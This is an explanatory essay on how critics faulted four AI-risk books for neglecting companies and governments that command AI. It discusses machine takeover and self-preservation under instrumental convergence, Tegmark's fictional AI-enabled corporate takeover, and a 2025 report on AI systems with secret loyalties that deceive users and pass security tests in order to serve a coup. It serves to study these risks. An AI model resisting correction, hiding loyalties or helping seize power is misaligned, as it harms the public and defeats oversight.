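# Criticism of the AI risk books of 2014–2020 for neglecting human power over AI

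## The books, their critics and the four charges

Four books published between 2014 and 2020 introduced a wide public to specialists' worry that people might lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. They are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The AI danger that most troubled their authors was a machine pursuing goals nobody meant it to have. Many of their critics worried more about the companies, governments and individuals who own, direct or command AI systems. These critics complained that the authors had overlooked these power holders, or had proposed remedies that would make a few of them stronger. Their complaint combines several claims that have to be judged separately.

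### The four books

Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that true artificial intelligence, if achieved, might be a graver threat to humanity than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and that careless development could end in extinction. The book is dense but became a New York Times best-seller. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that Elon Musk promoted the book on Twitter, that Bill Gates recommended it, and that the upper ranks of Silicon Valley had come to regard Bostrom as a sage.

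Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for the general reader. He surveyed a wide range of possible futures for jobs, warfare and political systems without arguing for any one forecast, and asked how people can make sure that future AI does what they want. The book was an international bestseller, and Barack Obama listed it among his favourite books of 2018.

Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. He argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers have been wrong to build machines that pursue fixed objectives, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes building machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from people's behavior. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, found the book much more accessible than Bostrom's.

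Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. His book *The Precipice* (2020), also for a general audience, covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, about ten of those roughly seventeen percentage points come from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match human ones.

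### The argument they share

Leaving aside what is peculiar to each author, the common case runs as follows:

1. Machines may come to outthink people in nearly every field.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very capable machine need not want what people want.
3. Whatever such a machine wants, it will probably get more of it by staying switched on and gathering resources.
4. Once it is more capable than people are, they may be unable to stop or correct it.
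5. So somebody has to work out how to control such a machine before anybody builds one.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, so a chess computer such as Deep Blue does not qualify. In *Superintelligence* (paperback edition, 2016), Bostrom illustrated the danger with gorillas. They are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on themselves, and people's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way.

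How fast this might happen is a separate matter, and the authors differ on it. Bostrom modelled the growth of a machine's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so. Past a "crossover point", the system itself supplies most of the effort, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Unless the difficulty rises as quickly, growth accelerates into what Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review, collected doubts about this. The researcher Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its later rate of progress, and the economist Robin Hanson thought innovation too widely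 spread for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Russell's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. As Slate Star Codex pointed out, he defends the much weaker claim that machines will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing.

The speed also matters politically, because a project far enough ahead of its rivals could impose its will on all of them. One possible result is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

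The argument depends mostly on its premises about goals. Brundage sets out the two theses behind them. Under the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain intermediate ones, including self-preservation, keeping their goals intact, and acquiring resources. The paperclip maximizer combines both theses. In the version Bostrom gave in 2003, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible resists any attempt to change that goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does this without any hostility toward people, who are not part of its goal.

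Such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe in Ord's terms. He defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), he explained that the second could happen if civilization collapsed beyond recovery, or if economic or political systems locked humanity into a dystopia. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if every computer in it obeyed the tyrant.

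The control problem is how to ensure that a very capable AI does what its makers intend. Alignment means making an AI system's goals or behaviour match what some person or group wants. Both definitions leave open who those people are, so a solution that works for a public laboratory might work equally well for a secret police. Bostrom recognised this in his 2003 essay, which gives two ways a superintelligence could fail to be philanthropic: its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals. The argument shared by the four books is about the second possibility.

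Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short restatement of his book, lays down three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is at first uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A robot built this way has a reason to let its owner switch it off, because the owner's attempt to do so is evidence that the robot has misread what the owner wants. The simplest version has one human and one robot. Russell writes that how a machine should act when it affects several people with conflicting interests is still an open research problem, and a critic concerned with power would start with that problem.

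### Four charges

The critics' objections come down to four, which call for quite different evidence.

| Charge | Claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The authors wrote too little about human power holders. | The text of the books |
| Distraction | The books drew attention and money away from present abuses of AI. | Research budgets, press coverage and laws, compared over time |
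| Debunking | The social position of those who fear superintelligence explains their fear; the evidence does not. | How people came to hold the belief, and whether their reasons for it are any good |
| Concentration | The authors' remedies against superintelligence would put power in few hands. | The design of the proposed institutions, and who would run them |

A reviewer can reject one of these charges and press another against the same book. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, called Russell's treatment of contemporary AI ethics commendable, which is hard to reconcile with a flat charge of omission, at least on present-day misuse. Yet her main objection was that too many people write about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice is more pressing. A book could also ignore companies and governments entirely without diverting money from other work, if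 no funders read it.

Debunking and distraction are also separate charges, though critics have often run them together. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, did so in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (The New York Times, 2016). She called the worry of Bostrom and Musk a distraction from discrimination already at work in machine-learning systems. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she added that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial apex predator. Even if she is right about where the fear comes from, the machines might still be dangerous. The fear might also rest on excellent evidence and still crowd out work on discrimination.

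The programmer Maciej Cegłowski separated two kinds of objection more deliberately in a talk that borrowed Bostrom's title, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He first disputed the premises. He then gave what he called outside arguments, about what belief in superintelligence does to those who hold it. He thought these should make people hesitate even if they found the premises persuasive. But the outside arguments mix two charges. He is debunking the belief when he describes it as a religion for atheists, and objecting to neglect of the present when he complains that people distracted by "a crazy idea" are in charge of a system of social control.

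The concentration charge is independent of the omission charge because an author may discuss concentrated power at length and still recommend it. Bostrom wrote that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, and in the same note he listed the advantages of having one. The note clearly addresses power, but a reader may still think Bostrom too hopeful about concentrating it. Conversely, an author who never mentioned a government or a company might ask only for openly published research on machine goals, and would then face the omission charge but not the concentration charge. The concentration charge can also apply even if the danger is real, since governments that take superintelligence seriously are the most likely to adopt drastic remedies against it.

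### The critics, 2015 to 2021

The people who made these objections came from several trades. The main ones, in order of date, are:

- 2015: Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, reviewed Bostrom's book and objected to leaving advanced AI to a small elite (concentration).
- August 2015: Miles Brundage, a science-policy researcher at Arizona State University, accepted the risk and asked for more democratic governance of AI.
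- November 2015: Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and commentator on technology, told Khatchadourian that the argument was really about religion (debunking).
- June 2016: Crawford, in the essay above (distraction and debunking).
- October 2016: Crawford again, with the law professor Ryan Calo. In the journal Nature, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use (distraction).
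- October 2016: Cegłowski, in the Zagreb talk (debunking and distraction).
- December 2017: Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, both writers of science fiction, likened the feared machine to the modern corporation.
- May 2019: Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher. Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom had pronounced AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes.
- February 2020: Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on stories about AI (distraction), and the philosopher Stephen Cave, also at Cambridge. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traced fear of superintelligence to a habit of equating intelligence with dominance (debunking).
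- December 2021: Divya Siddarth and six co-authors, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and Crawford. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, held that the pursuit of autonomous, human-surpassing AI concentrates resources and decisions in an engineering elite. Their target was the leading AI laboratories, so this is a relative of the concentration charge against the books.

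Some of these critics denied that superintelligence was possible, or that the idea made sense. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell's replies to an expert report stating that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, and to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet survive only because people allow it. Many members of Siddarth's group thought general intelligence was too poorly defined to be worth even opposing as a goal.

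In Idle Words, Cegłowski took a middle position that readers easily mistake for flat denial. He granted that minds arise from ordinary physics and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. But he doubted that a machine could keep redesigning itself to become smarter, or would want to, and he noted that progress in 2016 came from feeding large amounts of data into relatively simple networks. Other sceptics relied on the limits of the machines of the day, evidence that is now badly out of date. When Khatchadourian wrote, those machines could barely guide a robot to open a door.

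If superintelligence is impossible, all money spent preparing for it is wasted, so the distraction charge needs only some evidence that people spent it. A critic who thinks superintelligence is possible has to show that the preparation took resources from more urgent work and that this was a bad trade. Dihal made part of that case. She was content for a few brilliant people to study superintelligence, but argued that its arrival within a generation was a much smaller risk than catastrophic warming or a world war. Brundage avoided the comparison. He wrote that AI already touched billions of lives every day, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

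## Did the books leave out companies and governments?

Anyone can check the omission charge by reading the books, but the answer depends on what counts as leaving something out. An author can neglect human power holders in three ways:

- Silence: the author never mentions them.
- Bare mention: they appear, but the author does not examine how they might use AI to gain or abuse power.
- Diagnosis without remedy: the author does examine this, and proposes nothing to prevent it.

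The reviewers who made the charge seldom made clear whether they meant that the books ignored corporate power or that they offered no way to deal with it. One good page on the subject is enough to refute the first criticism, though its author may still have no idea what to do about the problem.

### The reviewers' complaints

Leonardo Impett, a scholar of digital culture, reviewed *Life 3.0* for New Left Review in 2018. He complained that readers learn more from it about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and even less about the part these systems play in global capitalism. Tegmark spends a whole chapter on how an intelligence explosion could help to colonize space, including black-hole power stations and laser-sail voyages to Alpha Centauri. Impett also objected that Tegmark recognises no limits on ambition except the laws of physics. This complaint is more serious,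 because it means Tegmark leaves out limits set by ownership, money or law. Impett plainly knew that companies appear in the book, since he retold its opening story, in which a company's AI brings about a world state that the company runs. His complaint is closer to saying that the book mentions companies but says too little about them.

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed Russell's *Human Compatible* for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019). He was hostile to much of the book, but extracts on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, show that he found Russell's discussion of the misuses of AI incisive and central to the book. He also thought Russell was unfair to the good that AI was already doing, for instance in disease detection and disaster relief.

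Leslie rejected the idea that a second intelligent species will ever arrive. Russell treats intelligence as skill in achieving objectives, which Leslie considered too narrow to support the prediction. He concluded that the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of autonomous technologies, and that managing superintelligent creatures is a false problem. This contrast depends largely on his scepticism, since only the would-be creators need controlling if no such creature is coming. But if one might come, restraining its creators matters even more, because they will decide how carefully to build it. A reader can therefore agree with Leslie that AI's creators need restraining and still share Russell's concern about superintelligent machines.

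*The Singularity Prophets* (Lee 2020), an essay by Benjamin Charles Germain Lee in the magazine Current Affairs, was the widest survey, covering Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Lee found almost nothing in their work about how technology relates to social and economic structure. He wrote that Russell gives algorithmic bias only a handful of some three hundred pages, and that Bostrom and Tegmark ignore the long history of technologies that have worked against people because of their race or gender. Tegmark imagines courts that use AI-assisted brain scans to make trials faster and fairer, and raises privacy as the worry. Lee asked whose brains the courts would scan. He also noted that Tegmark devotes a section to how slave owners justified slavery, but uses it to defend the possible rights of machines. Lee wrote that besides asking how much the machines will know,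 people should ask "whose interests will they serve?"

Lee and Leslie came to nearly opposite verdicts on how Russell's book treats present harms. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex, thought Russell's account of those harms was alarmist and that algorithmic bias in particular already got far too much attention. Lee and Leslie disagreed partly because Lee counted pages on bias, while Leslie judged the whole discussion of misuse, including surveillance and weapons. A page count is a poor measure of neglect because it doesn't show how good the analysis is.

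### What the authors wrote about power

All four authors say something about companies and governments. Bostrom brings in human sponsors as soon as he divides up the control problem, using the economic idea of a principal–agent problem. This arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act for it, and the agent has interests of its own. In a 2014 commentary on Bostrom's book for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the legal scholar John Danaher gives the example of a house buyer who hires an agent to find a home, when the agent wants the fee and won't have to live there.

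Bostrom sees two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The scientists and programmers may not act in the interest of the project's sponsor, which could be anything from one person to all of humanity, and the machine may not act in the project's interest. Bostrom spends little time on the first problem. Employers have long experience with disloyal staff, and he mentions background checks, software version control and independent auditors as ways to prevent sabotage. He warns that these precautions slow a project down, so a team in a close race may skimp on them. He spends the next several chapters on the second problem, which has no precedent.

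This division is better evidence for the omission charge than any page count. In both of Bostrom's problems, the party at risk is the one that commissioned or built the machine. Suppose a dictator pays for a superintelligence, hires loyal programmers and gets a machine that does exactly what the dictator wants. The dictator has solved both problems, but everybody else is at the dictator's mercy. Bostrom's division leaves out conflicts between the sponsor and the public, so it covers the public's interests only when the public is the sponsor.

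Bostrom does take up that conflict much later, in a chapter on strategy. He argues that everyone bears the risk of such a project, including people who never consented to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone share in the gains. He prefers projects with many sponsors, partly because they are more likely to operate under public oversight, which might keep "a clique of programmers or private investors" from capturing the benefits. He also expects governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that seems close to success, and he considers the possibility that a state losing the race will attack the leader, or that the leader will strike first.

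Bostrom also describes a simple model of competition between developers. Each team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for the precautions it takes, and the team that performs best builds the first superintelligence. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so in equilibrium no team takes any precautions. The danger falls as differences in capability matter more, because cutting precautions is then less likely to change who wins. It rises with the number of teams and, less obviously, with how much they know about their own and one another's capabilities.

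*Superintelligence 28*, the notes and comments from a 2015 session of an online reading group on the book, includes two criticisms of this model. One is that a team hoping to take over the world has a stake in its survival, so it would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a safer victory. Brundage made the other, pointing out that firms compete for markets while states compete for security, and that AI was already in an arms race driven by some mixture of the two. He wanted research on how AI development, national security and capitalist markets affect one another. Bostrom's teams differ only in capability and caution, so his analysis of their competition does not distinguish a start-up from an army.

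Tegmark gives human power far more room. He opens *Life 3.0* with a story, reprinted as Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, about people who take over the world with an AI that obeys them. The chief executive of a company handpicks a team, the Omegas, who build an AI called Prometheus and hide from their colleagues how close they are to success. They keep Prometheus off the internet and let nothing out of it except messages and documents. From there the takeover goes through several stages:

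1. Prometheus writes software that does small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, and earns about $1 million a day.
2. The Omegas put the money into animated films and series. Their media company overtakes Netflix within two months and takes in over $100 million a day after three.
3. Prometheus designs inventions, which the Omegas patent and sell through companies that appear to be unconnected.
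4. The Omegas launch free news channels and use them first to win the public's trust. About two years after they switched Prometheus on, they start using the channels to persuade.
5. They back parties that promise democracy, tax cuts, free trade and smaller armies, with the hidden aim of weakening every existing centre of power.
6. An alliance of companies under their control takes over the work of governments, and the dictators who hold out fall to coups and uprisings.

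Tegmark describes in detail how control of one machine, Prometheus, could bring in money, how money could buy influence over what people believe, and how that influence could win elections. He explains that the Omegas, who control it, could win the votes of the poorest half of humanity with a modest share of their profits, because that half had earned only about 4 percent of the world's income. Prometheus never disobeys the Omegas in the story, although Impett reports that Tegmark thinks it would eventually escape their control.

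Lee's complaint still partly applies here. The Omegas are idealists, most people's lives improve under them, and the resistance comes mainly from people losing wealth and office. People who had little power to begin with appear mostly as grateful beneficiaries. The Omegas value Mechanical Turk because it earns them more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on computing. Lee describes the same marketplace as the unseen workforce behind machine learning and gives its median wage as $2.75 an hour. Tegmark does not say what happened to the people whose tasks Prometheus took.

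Tegmark (2017) imagines a worse version of the Omegas' story in the fourth chapter, in a section on totalitarianism. He supposes that the Omegas' leader had the aims of a Hitler or a Stalin all along, or that power corrupted him, and describes the surveillance state that Prometheus could help him build. In the fifth chapter, Tegmark compares a dozen possible futures, and people remain in command in several of them. In one, they confine a superintelligence, and its controllers choose whether to use it for good or ill. In another, a human surveillance state prevents anybody from building a superintelligence. Impett's remark about the Milky Way fairly describes the book's proportions, but a reader who knew only his review would not expect this much about tyranny.

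Russell's chapter on misuse covers present-day surveillance, drones, faked videos, algorithmic bias, lost jobs and social media, and according to Slate Star Codex, he asks readers to take it as a call to act. The problem is that the rest of the book blames many of these harms on a single engineering mistake, which is telling a system to maximize some simple quantity at the expense of what people really want. Russell argues that a superintelligence would have the same fault on a far larger scale.

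Russell's explanation serves his argument well, but it tends to leave out whoever holds power over the machine. A video company that tells its software to maximize viewing time, and profits when the software does so, may have got exactly what it wanted, in which case nobody misstated the objective. The company and the people harmed by its videos have conflicting interests, and a machine that was better at learning the company's preferences would not reconcile them. Russell could reply that the machine he proposes would take account of everybody's preferences, not only its owner's, but somebody would still have to make the company use it.

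Ord goes further than the others in counting lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself. He classes it as a kind of "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but remains locked into a terrible form. According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, Ord sorts these dystopias by how many people want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most want a desired one. The entry's examples of enforced dystopia are George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, arguably, North Korea.

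In this scheme, according to a summary by Shortform, a publisher of book guides, a small regime could use AI to indoctrinate people and suppress dissent. The summary also says that companies competing for low costs and high incomes could leave most of the world's people in misery on very low wages, without anyone having chosen that result. Ord therefore recognises both governments and markets as possible causes of permanent disaster, but he gives them much less weight than machines that escape control. His table of risks for the next hundred years puts unaligned AI at one in ten. Dystopia has no separate entry and presumably comes under "other anthropogenic risks", at one in fifty.

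### The remedies they proposed

Of the four, Bostrom makes the proposal that bears most directly on companies. Under his common good principle, nobody should develop superintelligence except for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A firm could honour this by adopting a windfall clause, under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and all of humanity would share the rest. States could likewise agree that if one country's output exceeded, say, 90 percent of the world's, everybody would share the excess. Bostrom wanted people to accept the principle before anyone knew who would win, at first as a voluntary moral commitment that might later become law.

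Bostrom also argued from self-interest. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it has more than one galaxy available for each person alive. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so most should favour a deal that guarantees everybody a share. He saw that the argument is weaker for people who care about rank, because not everybody can be the richest, however many galaxies there are. This is a large exception, because the people most likely to own a superintelligence have usually come through a fierce competition for rank in business or politics.

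A firm gives up almost nothing by signing a windfall clause, because hardly any firm expects to reach the ceiling. The public therefore learns little from a signature about what the firm would do if it got there. By then the firm would own a superintelligence and might be beyond the reach of any court. Bostrom conceded that the guarantee is worth only as much as people can trust the commitments, and that lawmakers would have to turn the principle into specific, verifiable requirements. A comment in *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everybody would support the principle in advance, and that whoever then gained an advantage would refuse to share it. Another comment said the greatest danger was an arms race whose winner immediately used superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Readers who took the book seriously were thus raising the problem of human domination within a year of its publication.

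Even a firm that honored the windfall clause would share only its profits. It could pay every person on Earth a dividend and still keep sole control of the AI. Bostrom does discuss who should have a say in a project's aims, notably in his sketch of an isolated international project, but the windfall clause does not cover this.

Tegmark's remedy deals more with who commands AI and even less with enforcement. He ends *Life 3.0* with an account of a meeting at Asilomar in California in January 2017, where researchers agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under one of them, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve, rather than subvert, the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. Another closely resembles Bostrom's common good principle and adds that superintelligence should not serve just one state or organization. The Omegas violate the principle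 about civic processes at nearly every stage of their takeover. The principles would not have stopped them, because the Omegas work in secret and answer to nobody.

Russell relies mainly on better design, and for autonomous weapons he favours an international ban. He admits that design cannot restrain people who refuse to use it. In a passage that Lee quotes, he fears that "Bondian villains" might get around the safeguards and unleash superintelligences that nobody can control. The passage does not mention villains whose superintelligence works exactly as they intend, though they would be at least as frightening.

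Ord's AI policy recommendations include technical alignment research, international collaboration on safety, and a search for ways to govern advanced AI internationally. Any of these might make an AI-backed tyranny less likely, but he did not design them for that purpose.

| Book | What the author covers | Remedy | Kind of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Races between teams and states, disloyal staff, capture by insiders; little on a sponsor who turns against the public | A principle and a profit-sharing clause, both voluntary at first | Partial diagnosis, weak remedy |
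| *Life 3.0* | A company's takeover in detail; totalitarian and surveillance states | General principles, with nobody to enforce them | Close to diagnosis without remedy |
| *Human Compatible* | Present misuses, many of them put down to badly chosen objectives | Machine design, and a ban on autonomous weapons | Partial diagnosis, remedies for some misuses |
| *The Precipice* | Lasting tyranny as a kind of existential catastrophe; briefly, AI as a means to it | International governance of AI in general | Between bare mention and diagnosis without remedy |

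None of the four books ignored companies and governments, but critics can fairly say that the books offer much thinner remedies for human misuse than for disobedient machines. Bostrom wrote chapters on how to confine a machine, reward it, set tripwires for it and choose its motives, but only about a page on the common good principle and the windfall clause.

Another popular book of the time, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the science writer Brian Christian, connects present harms to future ones more closely. Christian begins with systems already in use, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and risk scores that American courts consult about defendants, then moves on to machines that learn their goals by watching people. He treats all of these as failures to make a system do what people mean. This answers Lee's complaint about bias far better than the four earlier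 books do. It is less helpful about power, because a system can do exactly what a police force wants and still give the people it watches good reason to fear it.

### Aligned with whom?

Lee's question about whose interests the machines will serve points to a stronger objection than a shortage of pages. It applies even if the authors are right about superintelligence and engineers one day solve the control problem. As a series of steps, it runs:

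1. If engineers solve the control problem, a very capable AI will do what its makers intend.
2. Whoever commands such a machine will be able to do more than before, to other people as well as for them.
3. Rulers and company heads have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused.
4. An obedient machine that takes over the work of those people will not refuse.
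5. So solving the control problem leaves open who commands the machine, and makes a bad answer to that question more dangerous.

The opening step follows from the definition of the control problem. The argument depends mostly on the steps about refusal. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers to cooperate, and each of them may resign, leak or disobey. Laws restrain powerful people partly because breaking them would require the help of so many others. Nobody had to plan this safeguard, and it would disappear if machines took over those jobs, even if the machines worked correctly.

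Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, suggests why people who think about controlling machines easily overlook who has that control. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the mathematical study of feedback and control, liked to illustrate the danger with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom and cannot make it stop. Elkus remarks that the poem takes the designer's point of view. He contrasts it with the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop she can neither replace nor protect. Intruders gradually take control of the laptop and use its camera and microphone to record her without her knowledge.

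Elkus only partly sides with the social critics. He draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who warned that knowing who made a technology, and why, does not reveal what it will do. As an example, Elkus cites the biographer Robert Caro's claim that the planner Robert Moses had bridges on the roads from New York City to the beaches of Long Island built low to keep out buses full of poor and Black passengers. Elkus reports that later work discredited the claim. Moses's prejudices were real, but they were a bad guide to the purpose of the bridges. An AI company's motives could likewise be a bad guide to what its technology will do. A well-meaning company might build something terrible, which is the danger described in the four books.

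Korinek, an economist, and Avital Balwit distinguish direct from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups and on society, including the costs it imposes on people who have no say in its use. More robust engineering helps with direct alignment. Problems of social alignment typically come from conflicts between individual and group goals, and dealing with them takes governance. Authorities have to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and devise new ones for the AI systems themselves. In these terms, most of *Superintelligence* is about direct alignment, and the common good principle is a short answer to a problem of social alignment.

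A defender of the books can reply that control has to come first. Bostrom writes that if nobody solves the control problem, it may scarcely matter how well people cooperate afterwards. A dictator whose superintelligence has escaped is in the same position as everybody else. This is a good reason to work on control, perhaps more than on anything else, but it doesn't justify leaving the question of who commands the AI until later. On Bostrom's own account, the first project to succeed might gain a lead that nobody could reverse, so that question might already be settled by the time engineers had solved the control problem. He evidently saw this, since he wanted people to adopt the common good principle long before anybody knew who would win.

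Another reply is that a machine designed to satisfy everybody's preferences will not help its owner oppress people. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a household robot. If it is loyal only to its owner, it delays another person's plane to free her evening, but if it weighs all human preferences equally, it leaves her to make her own dinner and goes abroad to help needier people. It is hard to see who would buy the impartial robot. A government buying robots for its army would have even less use for one that might side with the other country. Russell's design could solve the problem of command only if some authority could require every developer to adopt it, and the people who most need restraining may control that authority.

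The strongest reply is that an obedient machine might add less to its owner's power than the critics assume. If many companies and governments command machines of similar ability, each can check the others, as rival states and firms do now. Bostrom considers using such a balance to restrain machines, and points out that it fails once one of them has a decisive lead. A balance among their owners would fail in the same way. How dangerous an obedient AI would be therefore depends on how far ahead the leading project is and how many people have access to its best systems. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's case for a fast intelligence explosion has reason to expect a long lead, and so should worry more than others about who holds it.

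### The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

People who worked on the dangers of superintelligence eventually made this argument themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson also studies how long it will take to get from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence, and had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk.

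Their report is about how a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They describe several ways this could happen:

- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader, and no longer needs anybody's consent.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems with a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
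- A few senior people in a company or government keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

Tegmark's Omegas follow the last of these routes, so the idea was in print eight years earlier. Davidson and his co-authors also discuss the state, which in Tegmark's story is mostly an obstacle for the Omegas to outwit, and they propose remedies and say who should carry them out. They recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, have the systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced capabilities with several parties. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

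Secret loyalty is the clearest illustration of the question "aligned with whom?" An AI that deceives its users and seizes power for the executive who built it is doing what its maker intends, so it is not a failure under the usual definition of the control problem. Yet an outside inspector looking for the hidden loyalty would face much the same task as an engineer checking whether a machine has hidden goals of its own, so some of the research that the four authors called for could also help guard against human conspirators. Rules against helping with a coup, however, require a machine to refuse some of its owner's orders. An owner who is planning a coup has every reason to leave such rules out, so someone other than the owner has to be able to check for them.

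The report is an argument about what could happen, and its authors had no example of a coup by these means to cite. It shows that the problem could be analyzed in full on the field's own assumptions, which none of the four books attempted, but its appearance in 2025 doesn't show that the earlier authors were blind to the problem. A human seizure of power could also make a machine takeover easier. Anybody who used AI to seize a country would have to entrust the army and the ministries to the AI, and would have removed many of the people who could have stopped it if it turned out to be disloyal.

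## Did talk of superintelligence distract from present abuses of power?

Reading the books cannot settle the distraction charge, because it concerns their effect on reporters, researchers, donors and legislators. Bostrom could have written about tyranny on every page and still left his readers worrying about paperclips while their city bought software to rank residents by how dangerous they seemed. As an argument, the charge has three premises:

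1. People have limited attention and money for the problems of AI.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes some of both away from the harm AI already does, including what companies and governments do with it to people who have less power.
3. That harm matters more than superintelligence, or is at least more certain.

If all three premises hold, talk of superintelligence leaves the public less protected than silence would have. Almost nobody disputes the first premise. The second does not follow from it, though critics often write as if it did. An hour spent reading Bostrom might replace an hour of reading about police software, but it might as easily replace an hour of television, or make the reader curious about police software too.

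### The critics of 2016

In a June 2016 essay in The New York Times, Kate Crawford wrote that warnings by Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Meanwhile, she argued, engineers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorize people and choose which advertisements they see, and this might already be making workplaces, homes and courts less equal. Boing Boing quotes her conclusion that for people who already face marginalization or bias, "the threats are here". The funding is a reason to criticize Musk and Bostrom only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

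Crawford and Calo developed the case in October, the week the White House published a report on the future of AI that came out of four workshops they had helped to organise. They wrote that hospitals and courtrooms already used AI systems, but that there was no agreed method for assessing the systems' effects on people over time. They found three usual responses to worries about AI's social effects. Companies follow the law and industry practice, often only after bad publicity. Designers consult likely users about their values, assuming that somebody will build the system anyway. Commentators run thought experiments. The most discussed of these was a machine that rules or destroys humanity, for which Crawford and Calo cited *Superintelligence*. They also discussed the trolley problem, a puzzle from 1967 about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.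 Writers had applied the puzzle to driverless cars, but it does not help in deciding whether the money for those cars would be better spent on public transport.

Crawford and Calo wanted a fourth response, called social-systems analysis, which would trace a system's effects on everybody it touches, from conception to regulation. In Chicago, police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a study found that it made certain people more likely to be targeted by police but did not reduce crime. Social-systems analysts would look into the history of the police data and ask whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct. In another case, a program that predicted complications of pneumonia instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The program had learned from hospital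 records in which these patients rarely appeared as needing further care, because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care.

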